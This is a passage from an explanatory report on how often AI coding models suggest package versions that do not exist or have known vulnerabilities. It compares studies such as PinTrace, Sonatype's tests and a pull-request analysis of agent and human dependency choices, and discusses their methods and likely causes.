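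GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95.18% of library mentions in the inline format but only 6.45% in the explicit format, even though the prompt asked for versions in both. Since the format made such a large difference, Endor Labs' results could also depend heavily on its prompts, which it hasn't published.

Wang and colleagues then put every answer through the same checks:

1. They extracted each library and its version. If the model had given no version, they filled in the latest release on PyPI as of February 2026.
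2. They looked up the version on PyPI. It was invalid if it had never come out, if the package wasn't there, or if the maintainers had "yanked" the release, which means withdrawing it from normal use.
3. They looked up each valid version in their February 2026 copy of OSV's data.
4. They tested whether the versions worked together and with the code.

The second check is slightly too strict a test of whether a release exists, because Python's installer still fetches a yanked release if the manifest pins that exact version. The third check covered only the libraries in the model's answer, not their transitive dependencies.

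The study has three main measures. The validity rate is the share of versions that passed the PyPI check. The vulnerability rate is the share of valid versions with at least one known vulnerability. Task exposure is the share of the 1,000 tasks with at least one vulnerable version.

### About half of the versions passed both checks

In the inline format, between 36.70% and 55.70% of tasks had at least one vulnerable version, depending on the model. These are the results for the three commercial models:

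| Model | Mentions with a version | Valid | Vulnerable, as a share of valid | Tasks with a vulnerable version | Valid and free of known vulnerabilities (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.18% | 91.29% | 40.51% | 46.20% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.43% | 85.61% | 38.58% | 50.50% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.26% | 86.15% | 42.13% | 50.70% | 50% |

The last column, which does not appear in the study, estimates PinTrace's equivalent of the 20% figure by multiplying the validity rate by the share of valid versions without a known vulnerability. For GPT-5.4, this is 0.913 × 0.595 = 0.543, or about 54%. The results for all ten models lie between 48% and 54%, roughly two and a half times the share Endor Labs reported.

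The calculation depends on the validity rates, and Wang and colleagues give two conflicting sets. They report that 7–16% of the versions were invalid in their text, but 9–21% in their results table. Qwen3-30B has the lowest share of invalid versions of any model in the text (7.32%) and the highest in the table (20.61%).

Different denominators probably explain most of this. Qwen3-30B gave a version for only 26.83% of the libraries it mentioned, so its rate of invalid versions would look much lower if the researchers divided by all its library mentions than if they divided by the versions it wrote. Using the lower rate from the text raises Qwen3-30B's calculated share from 53% to 62%. The share for Qwen3.5-397B, the worst model in the text, stays at about 50%.

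Between 62.75% and 74.51% of the vulnerable versions had a Critical or High severity rating, compared with 28.90% of all Python vulnerability records in OSV. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. One version can have several flaws, and if the researchers rated each version by its worst flaw, versions will look more severe than individual records.

In the explicit format, the same calculation gives 77% for GPT-5.4, 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are higher because the models mostly stopped choosing versions and the researchers filled in the latest release, not because the models got better at choosing. GPT-5.4's 77% therefore reflects the state of the latest Python packages in February 2026 more than the model's ability to choose versions.

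Results drop sharply when the suggested versions must also be compatible. In the inline format, only 36.90% of GPT-5.4's tasks had no vulnerable versions, installed correctly and passed the automatic code check. The figure was 27.20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 26.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 19–21% for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-235B. The lowest figures are close to Endor Labs' result but don't confirm it, because they count whole tasks instead of single versions and require compatibility, which the Endor Labs figure does not.

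### What PinTrace's design does to its results

The researchers included only libraries with at least one vulnerability in OSV's data, reasoning sensibly that the others can't be used to test whether a model avoids vulnerable versions. But real programs also use libraries with no recorded vulnerabilities, and every existing version of those would pass.

The effect could be large. If half of the libraries in a typical project had no recorded vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.4 named real versions of them just as often, the share of its suggestions that passed both checks would rise from 54% to about 73%. Nobody has measured the actual proportion of such libraries, but any correction would move PinTrace's result further from CleanStart's 20%.

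Filling in the latest release caused a different problem, because the results then included versions that no model had written. The most common vulnerable version in the inline results is 6.0.1 of django, a popular web framework. It appears 400 times, across all ten models. Wang and colleagues describe it as a version that all ten specified.

Most of the 400 cases of django 6.0.1 were probably answers that just said `django`, to which the researchers had added the latest version. The models are very unlikely to have written that version themselves, because Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the knowledge cutoffs of nine of the ten models. The study also reports that GPT-5.4 never wrote a version newer than its cutoff of August 2025. Other models did write some versions released after their cutoffs, but the most widespread of these, numpy 2.2.5, came from only six models.

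These cases make up about 6% of the 6,378 vulnerable versions in that part of the analysis, so removing them would not overturn the main result. GPT-5.4's inline figures are fairly reliable because it left out the version only about 5% of the time.

Qwen3-30B left out nearly three-quarters of its versions, so most of the versions counted as its choices were the latest releases, which tend to have fewer known flaws. This may be why it had the lowest task exposure, at 36.70%. The other nine models ranged from 46.20% to 55.70%.

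The questions may have led the models to suggest old versions. Of the 1,000 questions, 313 date from 2020 and only 40 from 2025. A question from 2020 may contain code written for the libraries of that time, and a model that matches the style of the code may also pick a version from the same period. Developers who ask about new projects could get newer versions.

The sample is also less varied than it looks, because models often suggest the same versions. When they gave a version for the requests library, three-quarters of the time it was 2.31.0, which has known vulnerabilities. Ten combinations of library and version account for 26.34% of the vulnerable cases. If the maintainers of a few popular packages had released their last security fixes a little earlier or later, the overall rate could have been noticeably different.

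None of this explains why Endor Labs found a much lower share of good versions. Newer models don't seem to be the reason, because PinTrace also included three models from April and July 2025, and their calculated shares are 50–53%, about the same as the rest. All three often left the version out, though, which makes their results look better. Some of the gap could come from the packages tested, since Endor Labs also covered Java, JavaScript and .NET, while PinTrace was limited to Python. Details that Endor Labs has not published, such as its vulnerability database, could also account for some of it.

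### Two studies with much lower rates

Older and weaker models appeared to do far better in an earlier study. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1. Only 4.58–6.97% of the outside resources in the models' code were vulnerable versions.

The rate is probably low because of how the researchers checked for vulnerabilities. These resources were mostly JavaScript libraries and similar files that a web page loads from an internet address. The researchers checked them against a list of known flaws in 64 popular JavaScript libraries, so a flawed version of any other library would have passed. PinTrace has the opposite bias, since every library in it has a recorded flaw.

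Li and Gao also looked for invented versions of plugins for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically. They found rates from 2.22% to 9.12%, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest. But 70.29% of the plugins GPT-4o-mini suggested did not exist, so they had no versions to get wrong. If both percentages are shares of all the suggested plugins, GPT-4o-mini's rate rises from 9.12% to about 31% when only plugins that exist are counted.

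The most recent test, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), counted invented package names, not versions. It collected 199,840 answers from five models to Python and JavaScript questions. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names in those answers did not exist.

Here too, the ranking can depend on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages of the five models as a share of package mentions (5.02%), but the lowest as a share of answers (2.15%). It refused or returned no usable code in 31.51% of cases, and an answer without code contains no invented packages. The "no change" answers in the upgrade tests lowered the rate of invented versions in a similar way.

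Churilov also shows that a faulty check can inflate the failure rate. Earlier versions of the paper compared names with old package lists and counted some correct import names as invented packages. When Churilov checked the names against the live registries in November 2026, every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

None of these studies includes a model released after March 2026, so they can't show how often models released in the second half of 2026 suggest bad versions. The table below shows what each percentage measures. A lower number in one row does not mean that the models in that row did better, because the tasks, models and denominators differ.

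| Study | Task | Newest model | What the percentages are shares of | Missing or invented | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs | Suggest dependencies in a code editor, without tools | Unnamed, from before November 2025 | Probably all suggestions | 34% | 44–49% |
| Sonatype, first test | Recommend an exact version for an upgrade | GPT-5 | All recommendations, with each package version counted once | 27.76% | Not published |
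| Sonatype, follow-up | Same as the first test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Missing: all recommendations. Vulnerable: "no change" answers only | About 6% for the best models | 5–7% |
| Wang and colleagues (PinTrace, inline) | Answer a Python question and write a version beside each import | GPT-5.4 | Missing: versions given, or all library mentions. Vulnerable: valid versions only | 9–21% in the table, 7–16% in the text | 33–46% |
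| Li and Gao | Write code and GitHub Actions files | Llama 3.1 | Missing: plugins. Vulnerable: web resources, checked against 64 libraries | 2.22–9.12% | 4.58–6.97% |
| Churilov | Answer Python and JavaScript questions | GPT-5.4-mini | All package mentions | 3.63–5.02% (names, not versions) | Not tested |

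## Why do models suggest missing or vulnerable versions?

The same process can lead a model to suggest a version that was never published or a popular version with known flaws. A model without tools continues text with whatever its training makes likely, whether or not the version number is current, safe or real.

### From training text to a version number

A language model writes in pieces of text called tokens, which can be whole words or a few characters. During training, it processes an enormous amount of text and gets better at predicting the next token. It doesn't keep a searchable copy of that text.

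Suppose a developer asks for code that fetches a web page, with a version for each library, and the model has just written `requests==`. It then continues roughly like this:

1. The model gives every possible next token a probability. `2` gets a high one, because most manifests that pin requests give a version starting with 2.
2. The software running the model picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text.
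3. The model repeats the process with the longer text. After `requests==2.`, the likeliest continuation is `31`, and after that `.0`.
4. Once the number looks complete, a line break becomes likely and the model moves on.

A model suggests a version number without consulting a list of releases. A flaw in a package's version 2.31.0, for example, can change the suggestion only if the training text linked the flaw to that number strongly enough to shift the model's probabilities.

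Older releases tend to appear more often in training text because old manifests stay online, and developers copy version numbers into tutorials, forum answers and project templates that they rarely update. A release from two years before the training cutoff has had far longer to accumulate mentions than one from a month before. Security researchers have also had longer to find flaws in it, so the version numbers most common in the training text tend to have known vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues propose this explanation for their PinTrace results.

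Token selection can exaggerate the effect. If 40% of the training examples use one version and the rest are spread over fifty others, a model that usually picks the most likely continuation will suggest that version much more than 40% of the time.

### The chosen versions cluster around 2023

In PinTrace, 75% of the versions that models gave for the requests package were 2.31.0. For djangorestframework, a package for building web services, 73% were 3.14.0, and for numpy, a mathematics library, 43% were 1.24.3. These figures combine ten models from eight companies, so one company's training methods can't explain the pattern.

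The versions were also old. Each model's median choice came out between 9 and 31 months before its knowledge cutoff. The researchers describe five models in enough detail to compare the dates:

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Source of the cutoff | Median release date of chosen versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | April 2024 | The model's own answer | July 2023 | 9 months |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024 | The model's own answer | May 2023 | 19 months |
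| Qwen3-235B | December 2024 | The model's own answer | March 2023 | 21 months |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | The developer | About April 2024 | About 16 months |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026 | The model's own answer | June 2023 | 31 months |

For four of the five models, the median release date of the suggested versions falls between March and July 2023, even though those models' training cutoffs are up to 21 months apart. Qwen3.5-397B has a cutoff 13 months later than the two Qwen3 models, but its median release date is only one to three months later. If models suggested old versions simply because their training data ended too early, a later cutoff should have helped much more. GPT-5.4 did choose newer versions, so not every model follows this pattern.

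The cutoffs are uncertain because Wang and colleagues got six of the ten by asking the models, including the models with the 9-month and 31-month gaps. Qwen3.5-397B answered January 2026, but it came out on 15 February 2026, which would have left only weeks for training and testing. Its real cutoff was probably earlier and its gap shorter. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses a better method, which estimates where a model's training data ends by testing its knowledge of recent events. An error in the cutoffs would change the gaps, but the chosen versions would still date from 2023.

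The age of the questions might also have led the models to choose older versions, since about three-quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022. But if the models had matched each version to the date of the question, the medians would be around 2021. All five are later, so the age of the questions can explain only part of the pattern.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that repetition matters. The study collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which versions each model predicted best. The RedPajama models had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but they best predicted versions from 2019. A search of the training data found that newer web crawls still contained many old copies of the articles. The deduplication software had missed copies that differed slightly.

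Three other models best predicted the articles as they stood in March 2020. Their training data included a Wikipedia copy from that month, repeated three times. That copy was also about the newest in the data, so the result can't show whether repetition or recency mattered more. The RedPajama result is better evidence that common older text can outweigh newer text.

Version numbers may well work the same way, but Cheng and colleagues did not test them, and the models they studied are now old. Wang and colleagues measured what models chose but did not examine the training text. They call their explanation a "training-signal hypothesis" when reporting the gaps, but treat it as established elsewhere in the paper. Testing it would require counting how often each version appears in a model's training data, which is difficult because most AI developers keep that data private.

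The same problem seems to affect the code that uses a package as well as the version number. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for a program using LangChain, a fast-changing library for building AI applications. Three of the program's import lines didn't work with the current release, mostly because the components had moved to other parts of the library. They also attribute this to training on older code, again without examining the training data.

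### Where invalid versions come from

PinTrace's 2,998 invalid strings, out of 26,691 inline library mentions, comprise 2,757 hallucinated versions and 241 cases of name confusion.

A model can learn how a package numbers its releases without learning which releases exist. It may then combine familiar parts into a plausible version number that was never published. Li and Gao describe how a prompt can encourage this. If a developer asks for code that works with an older system, the model may name a version to meet the requirement and add convincing example code, even if that version doesn't exist.

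The 2,757 may include a few real releases that PinTrace rejected because their maintainers had yanked them.

Some invalid version numbers are real ones with the last part missing, such as `opencv-python==4.8.0`. OpenCV's release numbers have three parts, but its Python package adds a fourth. A tutorial that mentions "OpenCV 4.8.0" is therefore correct, but the same number fails in a manifest. Models from different companies drop the same part, which suggests that they learned to do so from similar text.

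Models can also continue a numbering pattern beyond the versions they have seen. Six models with stated cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025 suggested numpy 2.2.5, which came out in April 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models extrapolated from earlier releases.

This is convincing for Llama-4-Scout, which came out on 5 April 2025, but less so for Kimi-K2.5, which came out in January 2026 with a self-reported cutoff of April 2024. Kimi-K2.5 also suggested 95 versions released after that cutoff, the most of any model, as one would expect if its real cutoff was later. But a correct guess also passes the registry check, so a valid version doesn't prove that the model had learned of its release.

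Name confusion has a different cause. One of PinTrace's examples is `scikit_learn`. The package is named scikit-learn on PyPI and imported as `sklearn`. PyPI treats hyphens and underscores as equivalent, so the package would probably install, but importing `scikit_learn` would fail.

In other cases the code is correct and only the package lookup fails. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) gave six models 112 Python questions and could not automatically match 4 of the 87 imported libraries to a package, mostly because the import name differed from the package name. The code was valid, but a developer who tried to install a package under the import name could have problems. Some of PinTrace's 241 cases are probably of this kind, since a correct import line shows only the import name.

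### Most of the flaws were already public

Only a minority of the flaws in PinTrace's data fit the common explanation that models finished training before anyone found them. Wang and colleagues compared the publication date of each CVE with the cutoff of every model that had suggested an affected version. Across all ten models, 81.8% of the CVEs were public before the cutoff, with individual models ranging from 72.27% to 91.37%. The models could not have learned about the other 18.2% in training. A few of the flaws had been public for more than a decade.

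Qwen3.5-397B has the highest share, but that figure depends on a doubtful January 2026 cutoff. If the real cutoff was earlier, fewer of the flaws were public by then. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest share, which is based on a cutoff its developer published.

These percentages count each CVE once per model, however often the model suggested an affected version. A model's single suggestion of a version with twenty old flaws therefore affects the percentages more than a hundred suggestions of a version with one recent flaw. The share of vulnerable suggestions that involved only recent flaws could be much higher or lower than 18.2%.

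Even a model with perfect recall would have failed some of the checks. GPT-5.4's cutoff was August 2025, but the vulnerability data came from February 2026, and a release with no known flaws in August could have several by February. CleanStart did not look for releases that existed before each model's cutoff and still had no known flaws in February. Its data therefore don't show how many bad suggestions the models could have avoided, and don't fully support calling the exposure "avoidable".

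Information that was public before the cutoff may also be missing from the training data, or the model may be unable to recall it. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of how models handle new information, therefore checks which of its 1,827 questions about events before the models' cutoffs each model can answer without supporting text. Wang and colleagues infer from the dates that their models had some awareness of the flaws, but did not ask the models which flaws they could name.

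They argue that models fail to connect a version number with its flaws while writing code. This is plausible because advisories often give a range of versions. An advisory might list every release before 41.0.6 as affected without mentioning 41.0.3. To avoid 41.0.3, a model would have to recall the advisory and compare the numbers, whereas many manifests contain `cryptography==41.0.3` with no warning beside it. The explanation is also consistent with PinTrace, where an instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs made almost no difference.

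### How much does missing live data explain?

Sonatype puts more weight on information missing from a model's training data. Its best examples are packages that attackers compromised after the model was trained. For instance, GPT-5 recommended version 5.0.1 of color, which attackers hijacked after the model's cutoff. A lookup could have prevented this recommendation, but better recall of the training data would not have.

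Missing live data can't fully explain why models recommend vulnerable versions, because some of the versions they recommended in Sonatype's follow-up had flaws that had been on record for years. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both recommended upgrading Spring Framework, a widely used Java framework, from version 5.3.31 to 5.3.39, which still had CVE-2016-1000027. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a version of Ray, a tool for running programs across many computers, that was affected by CVE-2023-48022.

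Sonatype suggests that models rely on how recent a version seems and on patterns in version numbers. Going from 5.3.31 to 5.3.39 looks like a routine set of fixes, but Sonatype recommended 6.2.12, which is in a newer series. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which models also follow patterns in version numbers without checking for flaws.

Both explanations imply that models need current data when they make a suggestion. A lookup can reveal a flaw from last week as well as one from 2016 that the model failed to connect with the version. More frequent training should steadily improve the suggestions if the main problem is missing information, but it may help much less if old manifests outweigh new ones.

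So far the evidence is mixed. Qwen models with later cutoffs chose versions that were barely newer, which supports Wang and colleagues' explanation. But Sonatype found that newer models invent far fewer versions, so training can improve some of their choices. Wang and colleagues suggest giving versions with known flaws less weight in training, or labelling them. Training two otherwise identical models, one with one of these changes and one without, would test their explanation.

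### The answer format changes whether a model gives a version

A model can suggest a bad version only if it gives a version at all, and that depends heavily on the format of the answer. Both of PinTrace's prompts asked for versions, but most models gave them far more often beside imports than in a requirements file:

| Model | Library mentions with a version, beside imports | Library mentions with a version, in a requirements file |
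|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.18% | 6.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.26% | 8.48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.43% | 15.45% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.89% | 45.91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.83% | 59.19% |

Next-token prediction is a likely reason. Once a model has written `version==` in an inline comment, a number is almost the only sensible continuation. In a requirements file, a line with just `requests` is complete and very common, so the model can go straight to the next line. Wang and colleagues also attribute the difference to the format, though they did not test this token-by-token explanation.

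GPT-5.4 was asked the same questions in both formats, and it gave a version nearly every time the format called for one. Its low rate in requirements files therefore doesn't mean that it left the choice to the installer because it was uncertain.

Qwen3-30B gave versions more than twice as often in requirements files as beside imports, whereas the other models gave them more often beside imports. Those models include Qwen3-235B, which is also made by Alibaba and has the same stated cutoff, but gave versions 62.29% of the time beside imports and 43.49% in requirements files. A prompt format that leads one model to omit risky version numbers may therefore lead another to add them.

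## Are AI suggestions worse than the versions people choose?

AI suggestions are probably a little worse than the versions people choose. In the best available comparison, which covers real code changes up to August 2025, AI agents chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. Both rates are far below the 80% failure rate that CleanStart's headline implies.

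The 20% figure can't show whether AI suggestions are worse than people's choices without a human result for comparison. It would be terrible if developers given the same tasks chose good versions 90% of the time, but ordinary if they did so 25% of the time. CiOL's *AI Coding Tools Raise New Security Concerns for Enterprises* gives no human result for the same tasks. Neither PinTrace nor Sonatype's tests included developers doing the models' tasks, and Black Duck's audits don't separate AI's choices from people's.

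A fair human test would also be hard to design. Few developers could name a package's current release from memory, and they rarely need to, because they can look it up or let the installer choose.

### Real code changes by agents and people

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared dependency changes by AI agents and people in 2,807 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The changes came from pull requests, which are proposals that a project's maintainers can review before accepting. Agents made 33,596 of the pull requests and people made 6,618, with 117,062 dependency changes in total.

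The researchers took the labels "agent" and "human" from an existing dataset called AIDev. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that AIDev recognises agents by their bot accounts, by labels that agent platforms attach and by information stored with each code change. OpenAI Codex wrote 65% of the agents' pull requests. Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code wrote the rest, with only 459 from Claude Code. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) reports that data collection ended on 1 August 2025, so the results describe agents that are now at least 16 months old.

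Singla and colleagues sorted the changes to each project's manifests into additions, removals and version updates. They then looked up every added or updated version in ecosyste.ms, an open database of package information. They counted only vulnerabilities that were public before the pull request, whether an AI or a person had chosen the version.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
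| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those with a patched version already available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixes minus introductions) | −98 | +1,316 |

The agents therefore left these projects slightly worse off, while people left them better off. The agents' net effect of −98 counts dependency changes, but one version can have several flaws. Agents look considerably worse in the study's severity tables, which appear to count individual flaws. By that count, agents introduced 2,418 and fixed 1,439, a net effect of −979, while people introduced 1,309 and fixed 2,554, a net effect of +1,245.

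Agents and people introduced Critical vulnerabilities at almost the same rate, 7.7 and 7.6 per 1,000 versions. The agents' extra flaws were in the lower categories, including High, where their rate was more than double the rate for people (16.7 against 7.1).

The vulnerable versions that agents chose were also harder to fix. Reaching a patched release required a new major version for 36.8% of them, compared with 12.9% of the vulnerable versions that people chose. A new major version changes the first part of the version number and often breaks existing code. One possible explanation is that agents chose older releases, but the study does not report the age of the versions.

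### How much of the gap comes from the AI?

Singla and colleagues did not know whether agents and people were doing the same kind of work, and they offer the human results only as a "contextual baseline". People changed an average of 9.6 dependencies per pull request, compared with 1.6 for agents, which suggests that people did more of the large clean-ups. A developer assigned to clear security warnings will fix more vulnerabilities than an agent told to add a button, so the net effect partly reflects the tasks each was given.

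Removals add to the problem, because deleting a vulnerable dependency counts as a fix. Someone who deletes an abandoned example project gets credit for fixing every vulnerable package in its manifest. Removals made up 29.5% of agents' changes and about 37% of people's, a share calculated from the study's other figures.

The rates of 2.46% and 1.64% are better evidence, since they cover only versions that somebody added or updated. They may still be a little unfair to the agents, because the lookup seems to have checked only the new version. An update that removed four flaws and left one would count as a vulnerable choice. This could affect the agents' rate more, since updates made up 25.5% of their changes but only 15.8% of people's.

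With nearly 40,000 versions on each side, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if every choice were independent, but the choices may be far from independent. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 agent pull requests from the same dataset and found new dependencies in only 1.3% of them. Singla and colleagues' figures imply that agents made about 24,000 additions. If both studies defined a new dependency the same way, those few pull requests would have added more than 50 each on average. The definitions probably differed, but some pull requests must have added long lists of dependencies at once, and a few old lists could account for many of the 924 vulnerable versions.

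The measured difference between AI and human choices may be smaller than the real one, because some of the choices labeled as human were probably made by AI. When a developer accepts an AI suggestion in an editor and submits the code under their own name, the choice would normally be labeled as human.

### Why the rates are so much lower than in prompted tests

In PinTrace, about 40% of the valid versions that GPT-5.4 wrote beside its imports had a known vulnerability, roughly 16 times the agents' rate in pull requests. People's rate in pull requests was also very low, so most of this difference must come from the setting and the counting method rather than any special skill the agents have.

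The results depend heavily on which packages each study covers. PinTrace includes only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, while the pull requests could involve any package, including the many with none. The results also depend on the date of the vulnerability data. Singla and colleagues judged each version by what was public when the pull request opened, whereas Wang and colleagues judged every version by data from February 2026, months or years after the models' training ended.

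Invented versions hardly affect the pull-request study, because agents can correct them after a failed installation. Any invented version that remained would match no vulnerability record and would count as harmless. The same is true of a dependency without a version number. Twist and Zhang found that a quarter of the agent pull requests that added dependencies gave no version.

Agents can also avoid choosing a version from memory by using an install command that looks up the latest release. *YUL* tested two current agents on 60 tasks, three times each, that asked for a feature without mentioning any dependency. Without extra safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%). But 30 of the outdated runs for each agent involved GitHub Actions, which has no such install command. Both agents wrote tags such as `actions/checkout@v4`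 from memory when the latest release was v7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% and 22%.

In the npm and PyPI tasks, neither agent declared an outdated version. They mostly used commands such as `npm install` and `uv add`, which get the latest release from the registry. Developers use the same commands, and an agent and a person who both type `npm install react` get the same release, so the result doesn't show which has better judgement. These results measure age, not vulnerabilities, so they aren't comparable with the 20%, but they help explain why agents in real projects can do much better than models answering from memory.

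### GPT-5 against a simple rule

In a second comparison, Sonatype estimated how much more secure each of 856 business applications would become if its team followed GPT-5's upgrade advice, or if it moved every dependency to the most recently published release. Sonatype also tested two methods of its own.

| Strategy | Mean improvement in security score | Median estimated work per application |
|---|---|---|
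| GPT-5's advice | 120.4% | 192 hours |
| Always take the latest release | 267.1% | 314 hours |
| Sonatype, avoiding changes that break code | 258.4% | 58 hours |
| Sonatype, highest-scoring version | 306.7% | 196 hours |

Each component gets a security score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The score reflects the severity of the worst known flaw and the number of different types of vulnerability, with each additional type counting for less. Sonatype added up the scores before and after the upgrades and calculated the percentage increase. An application that went from 450 to 614 points would have improved by 36.4%.

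These percentages depend heavily on the starting score. A component that rises from 20 points to 100 improves by 400%, while one that rises from 80 to 100 improves by 25%, although both end up equally safe. A few applications in very poor condition can therefore raise the average a lot. The results show that the latest releases were safer than GPT-5's picks, but not that they were 2.2 times as safe.

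Invented versions probably explain only part of GPT-5's poor result. Sonatype does not say how it scored the 27.76% of recommendations that named versions that don't exist. If it counted them as no improvement, and they were spread evenly across the components, the real versions would have averaged an improvement of about 167%, still far below 267.1%. GPT-5's advice made 345 components less secure. The latest releases can also introduce new flaws, but Sonatype does not say how many components they made less secure.

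Taking the latest release needs more work because it often brings breaking changes, which force developers to rewrite code. Sonatype sorted upgrades into four bands by number of breaking changes and assigned hours to each band. Where it had no data, it guessed the band from the version numbers. The 314 hours and the cost of $29,516 per application, at an assumed $94 an hour, are therefore estimates. On these estimates, following GPT-5's advice took 39% less work than taking the latest releases but brought 55% less improvement.

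Sonatype's two methods did well on a score that the company designed. The comparison between GPT-5 and the latest releases is more trustworthy, because neither is a Sonatype product. But it doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with people, because few teams consistently choose the latest release.

### What most teams do instead

In 2024, Sonatype found that 80% of the dependencies in business applications had gone more than a year without an upgrade. A team that changes nothing gets an improvement of zero on Sonatype's measure, so following GPT-5's flawed advice would still have been better than leaving dependencies alone, as most teams do, provided that someone made the suggested upgrades.

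CleanStart also reports that in ordinary practice, about 95% of vulnerable downloads in 2024 had a fixed version available. Its press release credits this figure to "registry telemetry" without naming the owner. The source is almost certainly Sonatype, which maintains Maven Central and published the same number that year.

Sonatype describes the 95% in three ways. Its *10th Annual State of the Software Supply Chain*, the web edition of the 2024 report, first presents it as the share of vulnerable downloaded releases that already had a fix. Later in the same chapter, the figure describes components in business applications, where almost 95% of those with a vulnerability had a newer, clean version within a year. The executive summary of the full edition, *State of the Software Supply Chain* (2024), uses it for vulnerable versions among dependencies that teams had not upgraded. CleanStart's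 wording matches the first description.

The 95% figure probably covers only Java downloads, so it may not hold for Python or JavaScript. Security Magazine's *Can developers reduce open source cybersecurity risk?* (2022) reported that an earlier version of the figure, 96%, covered only Java downloads. The 2024 report analysed more than 1.5 trillion requests to Maven Central, and Sonatype's 2026 report repeats the 95% in a passage about Java.

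The 95% is a share of vulnerable downloads only, so it isn't a failure rate for people. Across all open-source downloads, Sonatype's 2023 figure was one in eight with a known and avoidable risk, according to BetaNews' *One in eight open source downloads have known and avoidable risks* (2023). That figure also counts downloads rather than decisions. Automated systems download the same packages every time they rebuild a program, so one old version in a busy system can account for more downloads than the choices of thousands of developers. In a recent snapshot, the three largest cloud providers accounted for 86.4% of downloads from Maven Central.

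Still, old versions stay in use for years after a fix appears. Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, became public in late 2021 and was one of the most publicised vulnerabilities of the past decade. In 2025, developers and their build systems downloaded vulnerable versions of Log4j more than 42 million times, 13% of all Log4j downloads that year.

The pull-request study has a figure more comparable to the 95%, which is the share of vulnerable choices for which a patched release was already available. That share was 86.58% for agents and 83.31% for people, so when either group chose a vulnerable version, it had usually overlooked a patched one.

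### Was there a clean version to choose?

PinTrace seems to suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues found 1,289 distinct library-version combinations with a known vulnerability. Only 63 had a release in the same major version with no known vulnerability. For the other 95.11%, a developer would have had to move to another major version or find a different library.

The two 95% figures can both be right, because the fix may exist only in a later major version. For example, version 2.6 of the Java library commons-lang has a known flaw, and the fixed release that Sonatype lists is 3.18.0. A program written for version 2 needs changes before it can use that release.

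A patched version may also contain other flaws. In the pull-request study, 58% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of people's could be upgraded to a patched release without a new major version. The PinTrace share is only about 5%, largely because Wang and colleagues required a release with no known flaws. They also counted each combination once, however often the models suggested it, so the 95.11% without an easy replacement is a share of distinct vulnerable combinations, not of all vulnerable suggestions.

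Even the newest release of a package sometimes has a known vulnerability. In GPT-5.4's requirements files for PinTrace, the researchers had filled in nearly 94% of the versions with the latest release, and about 22% of all the versions had a known vulnerability. Even if every version that GPT-5.4 wrote itself was vulnerable, at least 16% of the latest releases were too. A careful developer who always took the newest version would have failed PinTrace's test in those cases.

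A perfect score is therefore an unrealistic standard for either AI or people, at least for libraries with a history of flaws. A fairer comparison is how often each chooses a vulnerable version when a better one would have worked. By the nearest available measure, agents from mid-2025 did somewhat worse than people. They also fixed far fewer old flaws, but this may be because they were doing different work.

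Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, that comes close to the fairer test. Agents would work on real projects and be expected to avoid versions with vulnerabilities known on a fixed date when an acceptable alternative existed. The benchmark would compare AI systems with simple rules, such as reusing a package that the project already has. It doesn't include developers doing the same tasks, so the 20% figure would still lack a human baseline.

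## What happens when a bad suggestion is installed?

The 80% of suggestions that fail Endor Labs' test vary in risk. A missing version normally just wastes the developer's time, while a vulnerable one can stay in a program for years. A few suggestions are much worse because they lead to code that an attacker wrote.

### Suggestions that fail to install or run

In PinTrace, Wang and colleagues ran static checks on code with package versions written beside the imports. A task passed if its packages installed together and an automatic code checker found no errors. Pass rates ranged from 19.70% to 63.20% across models. Installation failure was the most common problem for every model, ranging from 124 of 1,000 tasks for GPT-5.4 to 472 for Qwen3-235B.

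Missing versions caused some of these failures, but conflicts between the pinned versions were the most common cause. Depending on the model, 8 to 134 tasks failed because an old package needed distutils, which Python 3.12 no longer includes.

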